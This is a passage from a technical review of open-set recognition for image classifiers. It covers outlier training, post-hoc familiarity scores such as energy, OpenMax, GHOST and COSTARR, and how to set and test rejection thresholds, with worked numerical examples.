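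At the other extreme, outliers that are nearly indistinguishable from a known class cause magnitude collapse. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness of equal targets. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but Outlier Exposure trains the network to give both classes the same probability. AOE replaces the equal targets with the network's own prediction at a learned temperature $T$, $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)/T)$. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 and $T = 2$, the targets are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so training pushes the predictions less strongly towards equality. A second term in the loss adjusts $T$ to bring the targets closer to equality, so that they don't stay too confident.

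On ImageNet-200, this lowered the false acceptance rate at 95 per cent acceptance by about 2 points compared with Outlier Exposure, both for unknowns similar to the known classes and for dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was 9.1 points for dissimilar unknowns but only 0.6 for similar ones. Softer targets should in principle reduce magnitude collapse, but the small gain on similar unknowns is weak evidence that they do.

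The objection therefore holds for unknowns that lie between the known classes and the nearest outliers, and for unknowns that resemble a known class in a way no outlier does. P2 and P3 contain many of the second kind.

### Artificial outliers

When no real outliers are available, researchers can make artificial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images, but the network memorised the noise pattern. Generated images worked a little better. On CIFAR-10, training with a generator that produces images near the class borders raised the AUROC from 88.1 to 89.6 per cent, and further training with real outliers raised it to 97.2. Other methods create outlier features instead of images. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), VOS estimates how each class is distributed in feature space and draws outliers from the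 low-probability regions of that distribution.

Koch and colleagues use *mixup*, which averages the feature vectors of two examples from different classes:

$$\tilde{f} = \lambda f(x_i) + (1 - \lambda) f(x_j), \qquad 0.4 \leq \lambda \leq 0.6 .$$

The average may land inside a third class. If three classes are centred at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the midpoint of the outer two is the centre of the middle one, and labelling it "unknown" makes the classifier worse at recognising that class. Koch and colleagues therefore keep a mixture only if its distance from every class centre exceeds a chosen multiple of the average distance between centres. Unfiltered mixtures made a nearest-neighbour classifier worse, but strictly filtered ones improved its AUROC by up to 3.4 per cent over training without outliers. A neural classifier did better without a strict filter, but gained mainly at false acceptance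 rates above 1 per cent. Because mixtures are easy to make, they are worth trying before collecting real outliers.

### Choosing the outliers

Suppose an engineer is training a classifier for 50 dishes, and users will also upload selfies and dishes not on the list. Selfies alone would teach the network little about other dishes, so most of the outliers should be food. A hundred photographs each of 200 other dishes are better than 2,000 each of ten. A smaller share of people, rooms and street scenes is still worth including, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that giving difficult outliers more weight made their network slightly worse at detecting noise.

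The outliers should come from the same kinds of camera and website as the known dishes, or the network may learn to recognise the source. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this with text, where detection improved significantly after they made the outliers look more like the known documents.

The engineer also has to remove known dishes from the outliers. If the training set has 5,000 labelled photographs of lasagne and another 500 are hidden among the outliers, a network with an additional output minimizes its training loss by giving typical lasagne a probability of only $5{,}000/5{,}500 = 0.91$. Other dishes that are indistinguishable from lasagne in a photograph have the same effect. If the classifier must reject them, the training outliers should include them, but an additional output with a magnitude-aware score is then safer than Outlier Exposure.

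The engineer should keep some outlier dishes out of training to test whether the network also rejects new classes. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the outlier classes and testing on the rest. The engineer should run the same test on a network trained without outliers, using the same score, and compare the two networks' correct classification rates for each known dish. If training with outliers raises the average rate by two points but lowers the rate for lasagne from 90 to 60 per cent, the engineer should examine the outliers nearest to lasagne.

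## Scoring familiarity with a network that is already trained

Many people who use a classifier cannot retrain it because they lack the data, the computing power or the right to change the weights. They can still compute a familiarity score for each input from the network's logits and feature vector. With most of these *post-hoc* scores, the predicted class is still the one with the largest logit, so closed-set accuracy does not change. The classifier loses a correct answer only when the input's score falls below the rejection threshold.

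### Three scores from the logits

The simplest scores need nothing but the logits $g_1, \dots, g_K$:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_i p_i, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_i g_i, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_{j} e^{g_j} .$$

The third is the *energy score*. The table applies all three to two inputs whose softmax outputs are identical.

| Score | Logits 9, 6, 5 | Logits 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.936 | 0.936 |
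| Largest logit | 9 | 4 |
| Energy | 9.07 | 4.07 |

A threshold of 6 on the largest logit or the energy accepts the first input and rejects the second. No threshold on the softmax probability can separate them, even at ODIN's high temperature, because that probability depends only on the gaps between the logits.

Energy and the largest logit are close relatives. It follows from the definition of the softmax that

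$$S_{\text{energy}} = S_{\text{logit}} - \ln S_{\text{softmax}} ,$$

so the energy exceeds the largest logit by at most $\ln K$, and the excess is greatest when the classifier is least sure. Logits of 4, 4 and 4 have an energy of 5.10, higher than the 4.07 for logits of 4, 1 and 0. Energy therefore rates an ambiguous input as more familiar than a clear one with the same largest logit, which is a drawback if the threshold should also catch misclassified inputs.

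On small images, scores that depend on the size of the logits have a modest advantage. In ten tests by Wang and colleagues with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and similar data, the largest logit averaged an AUROC of 92.5 per cent, against 91.6 for the softmax probability. On ImageNet, the ranking of the scores depends on the network. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for two sets of unknown classes from a larger version of ImageNet, one chosen to be easy and the other to be hard. The ResNet-34 figures come from *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), and the figures for MAE-H, a large vision transformer, come from *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025).

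| Network | Unknowns | Softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Easy | 78.5 | 81.8 | – |
| ResNet-34 | Hard | 71.8 | 73.2 | – |
| MAE-H | Easy | 79.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| MAE-H | Hard | 74.8 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

The largest logit identifies unfamiliar inputs better than the softmax probability with the older network but worse with the newer one, so advice based on one network may be wrong for another.

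### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer explain why the size of the logits can indicate familiarity. Training gives the network detectors for patterns, such as fur or wheels, that help it recognise the known classes. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer detectors, and the feature vector has a smaller norm and the largest logit is smaller. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, and images of the other four classes had about six.

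According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, the largest logit mainly reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer first identified which features respond to the object in a photograph and which to the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, blurred the object in each test photograph and recorded how every feature changed. They then measured how far each group of features lowered the largest logit in photographs of seven new kinds of object.

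In the photograph with the lowest score, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of 7.5. Another 1.1 came from features that are normally inactive when the object is present and lower the logit when active. Across all 857 photographs of new objects, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake. A known object that is partly hidden has fewer visible features and may look unfamiliar. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67 to 54 per cent. The classifier can also miss an unknown object when a known one is in the same image. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a machine the network has never seen. The dog activates all the dog features and produces a logit of 9, the machine adds nothing, and the classifier accepts the photograph as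 a dog. The label is correct, but a robot that needs to notice the machine will miss it. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, which helps only if the detector can locate unfamiliar kinds of object.

Unknown inputs that resemble a known class are harder to reject because they contain the familiar features. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

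If rejection depends on missing features, better detectors for the known classes should improve it. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, and used the largest logit among the ten shared classes as the familiarity score for both. The additional training raised the AUROC from 75.7 to 88.6 per cent when ten further classes served as unknowns. This approach requires retraining, but the result also suggests that someone choosing among already trained networks should consider one trained on many more classes than the task needs.

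### Distances in feature space

A more direct way to look for novelty is to measure how far the feature vector lies from those of the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* from $f(x)$ to the mean $\mu_k$ of class $k$ is the square root of

$$d_k(x)^2 = (f(x) - \mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_k) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within the classes, usually one matrix for all of them. Dividing by the covariance puts the features on a common scale. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 0.1, and only 1 when it is 1. The familiarity score is $-\min_k d_k(x)^2$.

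The shared-covariance distance did badly in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. Its AUROC was 59.7 per cent on the CIFAR-10 split, against 88.3 for the largest logit, and 51.5 on the hard ImageNet unknowns, close to chance. They attribute this to the shared covariance, which gives each feature the same importance for every class, whereas a logit uses the weights the network has learned for that class. Training on 80 additional classes hardly helped the distance, which reached only 58.8 per cent on CIFAR-100.

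Measuring distances to individual training examples avoids the assumption that each class forms one round cloud. The nearest-neighbour distance from one-class recognition also works here, using the stored examples of all known classes. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes a related method, NNGuide, as adjusting the classifier's confidence according to how close the input is to known examples. NNGuide led the ImageNet ranking of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, but Rabinowitz and colleagues found that it transferred poorly to newer networks. With MAE-H, its AUROC was 55 per cent when the unknowns came from NINCO, a set of photographs selected to contain no ImageNet objects. The plain softmax probability reached 83 per cent in the same test.

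### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult also use distances, but they measure them between vectors of logits. They reason that related classes respond together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, while a fooling image may raise only the hammerhead logit. Their method, OpenMax, needs one pass over the training data and then a small calculation for each input.

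1. For each class $j$, average the logit vectors of the correctly classified training examples to get a mean vector $\mu_j$.
2. Compute the distance from each of these examples to $\mu_j$, and keep the largest ones. Bendale and Boult kept 20.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the distances kept. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, recommends this family for such extremes. The fit gives
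$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$
for $d > \tau_j$ and zero otherwise. It estimates the probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for the class.
4. For a new input, rank the classes by logit. For the class at rank $r$ among the top $\alpha$, compute the weight $\omega = 1 - \frac{\alpha - r}{\alpha} F(d)$. All other classes get a weight of 1.
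5. Multiply each logit by its weight, and give what this removes to a new "unknown" logit, $\hat g_0 = \sum_i g_i (1 - \omega_i)$.
6. Apply a softmax to the $K + 1$ values. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm printed in the paper omits the "1 −" from $F$, but its text calls for the full distribution function.)

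Suppose there are ten classes, $\alpha = 10$, and the logits are 10, 6, 2 and seven zeros. The input is far from the first class, with $F = 0.8$, moderately far from the second, with $F = 0.5$, and within the normal range of the third, with $F = 0$. The first weight is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$ and the second is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The first three logits become 2.8, 3.6 and 2, and "unknown" gets a logit of $7.2 + 2.4 = 9.6$, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.995. An ordinary softmax on the original logits would have given the first class a probability of 0.98.

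The second class also now scores higher than the first. OpenMax can therefore change the predicted class of an input it accepts, which can change closed-set accuracy. The calculation relies on the top logits being positive, since a negative one would lower the "unknown" value.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, with 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax correctly classified or rejected 3,450 more images than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Half of the unknowns were fooling images, which OpenMax rejects especially well, so the gain on ordinary photographs was probably smaller.

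Rabinowitz and colleagues later criticized the method, citing a large-scale evaluation in which it did worse than simple baselines. They also objected that the fit depends on the few most extreme training examples, which are the most likely to be mislabeled.

### PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR

According to the familiarity hypothesis, unknown inputs have short feature vectors. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite for large networks trained on ImageNet. For one class, 20 known images had an average feature magnitude of 3.5, while unknown images that the network assigned to the same class averaged between 5.3 and 5.9, depending on their source. Multiplying the published averages suggests logits of about 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknowns, so the logit could hardly separate them.

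The two findings are compatible. A network with 1,000 classes has detectors for many patterns, and an unknown object can activate many of them without activating those that matter for the predicted class. That class's weights are close to zero for the irrelevant features, so they barely affect its logit. *COSTARR* reports that unknowns don't have consistently larger or smaller features, and that the pattern varies even between classes of one network.

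*PostMax* divides the largest logit by the feature magnitude:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\max_i g_i(x)}{\|f(x)\|}, \qquad S_{\text{PostMax}} = \Psi(\ell(x)) .$$

$\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a generalized Pareto distribution, another family from extreme-value theory. Cruz and colleagues fit this distribution to the values of $\ell$ for all correctly classified training images. $\Psi$ maps the ratio to a number between 0 and 1. Because it never decreases, it cannot reverse the order of two inputs, so any better separation comes from the division. PostMax uses the feature magnitude only in this division, which, without offsets, cancels the magnitude and leaves $\|w_i\| \cos\theta_i$.

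*GHOST* compares each feature with its usual range. For every class $k$, it stores the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of each feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images. With $k$ as the predicted class, the score is

$$S_{\text{GHOST}} = \frac{g_k(x)}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sum_{d} \frac{|f_d(x) - \mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}} .$$

*COSTARR* compares two versions of the features, before and after multiplication by the class's weights. It joins them into one vector, $c_k(x) = [\,f(x),\ f(x) \odot w_k\,]$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and measures the angle to the class average $\bar c_k$:

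$$S_{\text{COSTARR}} = \lambda(x) \cdot \frac{1 + \cos(c_k(x),\, \bar c_k)}{2} .$$

The factor $\lambda(x)$ is the largest logit, rescaled so that the range found in training runs from 0 to 1.

To see how the scores differ, suppose there are two features and the predicted class has weights $(1, 0)$ and no offset, so its logit depends only on the first feature. The class's training images have mean features $(3, 1)$, each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the training logits range from 1 to 5.

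| Score | Known, $(3.5, 0.5)$ | Unknown with an extra feature, $(3.5, 6)$ | Unknown with weak features, $(1.5, 0.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| PostMax ratio $\ell$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| GHOST | 1.75 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| COSTARR | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The largest logit fails to detect the unknown input with the extra feature, and PostMax fails to detect the one with weak features. GHOST and COSTARR score both unknowns lower than the known input, though COSTARR scores the one with the extra feature only slightly lower.

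The middle column could also describe the dog beside the unfamiliar machine, so scores of this kind may respond to the machine when a logit does not. They may also reject an image of a dog beside a bicycle, even when both are known classes. Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejected ImageNet photographs containing several objects.

On MAE-H, GHOST clearly outperformed the simpler scores. Rabinowitz and colleagues set each threshold so that the network kept 95 per cent of its closed-set accuracy. At these thresholds, GHOST accepted 35 per cent of the NINCO unknowns, while the softmax probability and the largest logit each accepted 51 per cent. On OpenImage-O, a more varied set of photographs, GHOST accepted 17 per cent of the unknowns and the other two scores each accepted 39 per cent.

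GHOST also made correct classification rates more even across the known classes. At a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent on NINCO, the standard deviation of these rates was 0.21 times their mean, compared with 0.45 times for the softmax probability. The method assumes that each feature roughly follows a bell curve within a class. It did poorly on DenseNet-121, where a statistical test rejected that assumption for 8 per cent of the features, compared with about 3 per cent or less for the other networks. DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four networks, so the cause of the poor result is uncertain.

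*COSTARR* reports these areas under the open-set curve, in per cent, with ImageNet as the known data and NINCO as the unknowns:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | MAE-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 62.5 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| Softmax probability | 66.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| PostMax | 62.4 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| COSTARR | 69.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 81.2 |

PostMax helps on the three newer networks but not on ResNet-50. COSTARR is best on all four, and its advantage does not depend much on combining the two versions of the features. On Hiera-H, comparing only the original features with the class averages already gave 80.9 per cent. The combination mattered more on ResNet-50, where the original features alone gave 68.1 per cent.

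The main comparison in *COSTARR* does not include GHOST. Rabinowitz and colleagues report an area of 81 per cent for GHOST on MAE-H with the same unknowns, but they also report 78 per cent for the plain softmax probability, compared with 75.5 per cent in *COSTARR*. The two sets of results therefore do not show which method is better.

The gains also depend on how the network was trained and how the threshold was set. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* reports that GHOST and PostMax can do worse than the softmax probability when the network was trained with outliers. When Cruz and colleagues set the threshold for Hiera-H using the easy ImageNet unknowns and tested on the hard ones, PostMax had an operational accuracy of 63.4 per cent, against 67.3 for the softmax probability, although PostMax had the higher AUROC. Results on these two sets are weak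 evidence, because more than 40 per cent of their content overlaps with the known ImageNet classes, according to an analysis that *COSTARR* cites.

All three methods need few computing resources. For a network with 1,280 features and 1,000 classes, GHOST and COSTARR each store about 2.6 million numbers, and PostMax stores three.

### Does a better classifier reject better?

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported that networks with higher closed-set accuracy were also better at recognising unknown classes, and that the largest logit of a well-trained classifier could match specialised methods. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) concludes that improving accuracy may be a straightforward way to improve open-set recognition. The familiarity hypothesis makes this link plausible, because a network with more reliable features for its known classes should show a clearer drop when those features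 are missing. Part of the link is automatic when researchers measure the area under the open-set curve because, unlike AUROC, that area cannot exceed closed-set accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that better accuracy on known classes went with better detection of unfamiliar inputs on small datasets, but with worse detection on large ones.

Newer results are just as mixed. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compared two networks that identify cows from photographs of their muzzles. Their closed-set accuracies were nearly equal, at 99.5 and 99.9 per cent. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent, the first identified 93.6 per cent of the known cows and the second 96.1. The more accurate network also identified more of the known cows, but nobody could have predicted the size of the gap from the accuracies.

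*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) is a clearer exception. Its method detected new kinds of attack substantially better than every method it was compared with, including DOC and OpenMax, but was less accurate on the known classes.

Low accuracy is a better guide to rejection than high accuracy, because no post-hoc score can supply distinctions that the features lack. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), the network correctly classified between 55 and 74 per cent of known seizures, depending on which seizure type was left out of training. The energy score separated known from unknown types with an AUROC of 64 per cent, and the softmax probability with 55 per cent. At a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent, even with the energy score, only 17.5 per cent of known seizures were both accepted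 and correctly classified. Among accurate classifiers, one has to measure rejection directly.

### When the classes are a list in a prompt

A vision–language model is a network trained on images together with text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a list of class names that the user supplies, without further training on those classes. Miller, Suenderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that the list limits the model to a closed set of classes, even though its training data covered a vast range of objects. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the model must give a zebra one of those two names, even if its training images included many zebras. An input is therefore unknown if its class is missing from the list, whether or not that class appeared in the training data.

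*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* reports that adding more names as a remedy made both ordinary classification and the handling of unknowns worse. Each new name is another possible wrong answer, and no list can cover every possible input.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, studied a related design for aerial and satellite photographs. The prompt lists the classes as lettered options, and a small vision–language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, computes a logit for each letter. No letter stands for "none of the above". They compared the largest letter probability with distances computed from the same hidden vector. To compute the distances, they made a prototype for each known class by averaging the vectors of 16 labelled images.

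They used two collections, UCM and AID, and treated some classes of each as unknown. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Known and unknown classes | Fine-tuned on | Letter probability | Cosine to prototype | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, 14 and 7 | AID | 38.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |
| UCM, 14 and 7 | The 14 known classes | 76.4 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| AID, 20 and 10 | UCM | 73.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
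| AID, 20 and 10 | The 20 known classes | 96.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

In the first row, the model was more confident about the unknown classes than about the known ones. The letters identified only 27 per cent of the known images correctly in that row, so the probabilities had little to do with the images. After fine-tuning on the known classes alone, the model was no longer more confident about the unknown classes.

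The rows with fine-tuning on the known classes are the fairer test, because in the other rows the prototypes use labelled images from a collection that the letters were never trained on. The distances still performed better with fine-tuning. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known images, the letter probability accepted 67 per cent of the unknown UCM images, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 29 per cent. For AID, the rates were 12 and 2.5 per cent.

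The same kind of distance was nearly useless in the networks of Dietterich and Guyer, which had learned their features from the known classes alone, or from those and a few dozen others. The model used by Chen and colleagues had first trained on a large collection of images and text. Pretrained features made a similar difference in one-class recognition. The fine-tuning data for Chen and colleagues' model did not include the unknown classes, but the earlier collection may well have included airports, harbours and other scenes like them.

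## Setting the threshold and testing it

The best threshold for a familiarity score depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how many unknown inputs the classifier will receive, and a training set of known classes contains no information about either.

### Chow's rule

Suppose first that every input belongs to a known class. A wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs $c$, and a right answer costs nothing. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the true probability of the most likely class for the input $x$. Accepting $x$ then costs $1 - p_{\max}(x)$ on average and rejecting it costs $c$, so the classifier should accept when

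$$p_{\max}(x) \geq 1 - c .$$

Chow published this rule in 1970. If a human check costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the threshold is 0.9. With $K$ classes, the largest probability is at least $1/K$, so a classifier should never reject if $c$ is above $1 - 1/K$.

### Adding unknowns

Now let unknowns make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs, let accepting one cost $u$, and suppose that rejecting one costs nothing. Write $p_K(x)$ and $p_U(x)$ for the probability densities of known and unknown inputs. Around $x$, known inputs occur in proportion to $(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)$ and unknowns in proportion to $\pi\, p_U(x)$. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

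$$(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)\,\big(1 - p_{\max}(x)\big) + \pi\, p_U(x)\, u \;<\; (1-\pi)\,p_K(x)\, c .$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)$ gives the rule

$$1 - p_{\max}(x) + u\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_U(x)}{p_K(x)} \;<\; c .$$

Where known inputs never occur, $p_K(x)$ is zero and the classifier should always reject. If rejecting an unknown also incurs a loss of $c$, the same rule holds with $u - c$ in place of $u$.

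The rule adds a measure of ambiguity to a measure of novelty, whose weight depends on the share of unknowns. The table shows the rule applied to two inputs with $u = 1$.

| Input | Chance of error if known | Density ratio $p_U/p_K$ | Cost of accepting, $\pi = 1\%$ | Cost of accepting, $\pi = 20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.270 |

B is safer to accept when unknowns are rare, and A is safer when they are common. Confidence alone always ranks B above A, and the density ratio alone always does the reverse. Neither score can therefore rank inputs correctly in both cases, unless the two scores happen to rank all inputs in the same order. For fixed $\pi$ and $u$, the left side of the rule is a single score, but changing either value changes its ranking.

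*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule in different notation. The rule reduces to Chow's rule if accepting unknown inputs is not penalised, and to a threshold on the density ratio if mistakes on known inputs are not penalised. The paper also shows that a threshold on the largest softmax probability can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if ten known classes are equally likely for an input, each gets a softmax probability of 0.1, whether the chance that the input is unknown is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

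Heng and Soh arrive at a single score by another route. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, it implies that the fewest wrong ones get through if the classifier accepts inputs with a high ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)} ,$$

where the two densities describe the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and wrongly. Any known-class label for an unknown is wrong, so unknowns count towards $p_{\text{wrong}}$. This agrees with the extended rule when an accepted unknown costs as much as any other mistake and every rejection costs $c$. The rule then accepts an input exactly when its total probability of getting a wrong answer is below $c$. But $p_{\text{wrong}}$ mixes misclassified known inputs with unknowns, so the score still depends on $\pi$.

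Heng and Soh prove that the largest softmax probability is an optimal score if it equals the probability that the answer is right. A softmax over $K$ known classes cannot meet this condition on unknowns, because its largest output is at least $1/K$ while the probability of a right answer is zero. Heng and Soh's own scores compare an input's distance from correctly classified training examples with its distance from misclassified ones. This is a sensible way to estimate the ratio for mistakes on known classes, but unknowns may lie far from the misclassified examples.

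The density ratio is hard to estimate in either approach, because nobody has a sample of future unknowns. Narasimhan and colleagues replace it with an existing familiarity score. They measured the area under a risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, and counted an accepted unknown three times as much as a mistake on a known input. For a CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as unknowns, the area was 0.318 for the softmax probability and 0.204 for the better of two combined scores. On ImageNet, that combination beat the softmax probability on five of eight sets of unknowns. The other combination, which used the size of the feature vector, was worse than the softmax probability on all eight, so a correct formula does not help if the ratio is poorly estimated.

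They also tried learning the ratio from unlabelled images that mixed known and unknown inputs, as a deployed classifier would collect. When the unknowns came from the same dataset as the test unknowns, the learned ratio beat both ready-made scores on five of seven datasets. When the unknowns came from elsewhere, it beat both in only three of ten comparisons.

### What known data can guarantee

An engineer who has no examples of unknown inputs can still control how many known inputs the classifier rejects. Suppose 999 known inputs were held out of training. If a new known input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. A classifier that rejects the new input when its score is among the 50 lowest therefore has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it.

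Conformal prediction is a family of methods built on this argument. It needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of the score's distribution. The 5 per cent is an average over possible sets of 999 inputs. For a particular set, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.7 and 6.4 per cent.

The ranking argument holds even for a useless familiarity score. If the score is a random number, the classifier still rejects 5 per cent of known inputs, but it accepts 95 per cent of unknown ones.

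Selective-risk guarantees instead limit the share of wrong answers among accepted inputs. Such guarantees are harder to give when engineers try many thresholds on the same data and keep the one that looks best, as they usually do. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) allows for this search with a procedure that chooses from a grid of thresholds fixed in advance. The procedure gives an upper bound on the risk among accepted inputs, a lower bound on the share accepted, and a lower bound on the average benefit after subtracting a penalty for rejections. All three bounds hold together with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is infeasible.

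A guarantee is hardest to obtain when the classifier accepts few inputs, because the risk must then be estimated from those few. If $a$ is the smallest share of inputs the classifier is allowed to accept, the safety margin grows like $1/a$ in a standard method and like $1/\sqrt{a}$ in Yu and Liu's method. For $a = 0.01$, these factors are 100 and 10. On the image-labelling dataset COCO, Yu and Liu's method could certify an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than the standard method could, but the standard method did better on ADE20K, another image-labelling dataset.

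Yu and Liu assume that the certification data and later inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and they do not claim robustness to a change in that distribution. Suppose a certificate based on known inputs bounds the risk at 5 per cent with 60 per cent accepted. If 200 of the next 1,000 inputs are unknowns, and the classifier accepts them all along with 480 of the 800 known inputs, it gives 680 answers. Up to $24 + 200 = 224$ of these are wrong, which is a risk of up to 33 per cent. Including unknowns in the certification data would avoid this, but only as long as their kind and share stay the same.

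No method can limit the false acceptance rate for arbitrary unknowns without rejecting every input, because all the unknowns might fall inside the region the classifier accepts, which would make the rate 100 per cent. A useful bound requires either an assumption about where the unknowns lie or a sample of them, and a sample from one source gives no bound for other sources.

### How the share of unknowns changes the result

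The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs if a classifier accepts 95 per cent of known inputs and 30 per cent of unknown ones.

| Share of unknowns | Known inputs rejected | Unknowns rejected | Rejections that are right | Accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 70 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 450 | 700 | 61% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 250 | 3,500 | 93% | 24% |

When 1 per cent of inputs are unknown, the classifier rejects 565 inputs, and seven out of eight of them belong to known classes. When 50 per cent are unknown, nearly all rejections are correct, but almost a quarter of the accepted inputs are unknown. The classifier, its threshold and its AUROC are the same in every row.

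An unknown input is $0.70/0.05 = 14$ times as likely to be rejected as a known one, so odds of 1 to 99 that an input is unknown become 14 to 99 among rejected inputs. Among accepted inputs, the odds are multiplied by $0.30/0.95 = 0.32$.

The best threshold also changes with the share of unknown inputs, $\pi$. Suppose $c = 0.1$, $u = 1$, and the classifier would certainly label an input correctly if it were known. The extended rule then accepts the input when $p_U/p_K$ is below $0.1\,(1-\pi)/\pi$, which is 9.9 when unknowns make up 1 per cent of inputs and 0.1 when they make up 50 per cent. When unknowns are rare, the rule therefore accepts even an input that is several times more typical of unknowns than of known classes.

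In use, the overall rejection rate gives a rough estimate of $\pi$, the share of inputs that are unknown. For this classifier the rate is $0.05 + 0.65\,\pi$, so if it rejects 11.5 per cent of its inputs, about 10 per cent are probably unknown. The estimate fails if the real unknowns are easier or harder to reject than the test ones. A dirty lens could also raise the rejection rate even when there are no unknowns.

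### Choosing the unknowns for a test

A single average over near and far unknowns depends on how many of each the test contains. If a classifier accepts 2 per cent of house numbers and 60 per cent of unfamiliar animals, a test with nine house numbers for every animal gives a false acceptance rate of 7.8 per cent. Reports should give the two rates separately, at the same threshold. The near unknowns should include classes that training did not require the network to tell apart from a known one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. With dogs as the unknowns, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, because telling cats from vehicles does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

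A test also has to distinguish new classes from changed conditions. Suppose all the known animals in a test were photographed by day and all the unknown ones by night. A classifier that rejected every night photo would get a perfect score. Adding photos of known animals at night and unknown animals by day would reveal this, because the classifier would still reject every night photo and accept every day photo. Whether a classifier should reject known animals at night depends on the application, so the tester has to decide this before the test.

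Errors in the test labels can make good rejection look poor. Suppose a classifier accepts 95 per cent of known inputs and 5 per cent of true unknowns. If a tenth of the "unknown" test images actually show known classes, the measured false acceptance rate is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 95 = 14$ per cent. With an overlap of 40 per cent, roughly the figure reported in the previous section for the easy and hard ImageNet unknowns, the measured rate would be 41 per cent. A classifier that wrongly rejected more known images would have a lower measured rate on such a test.

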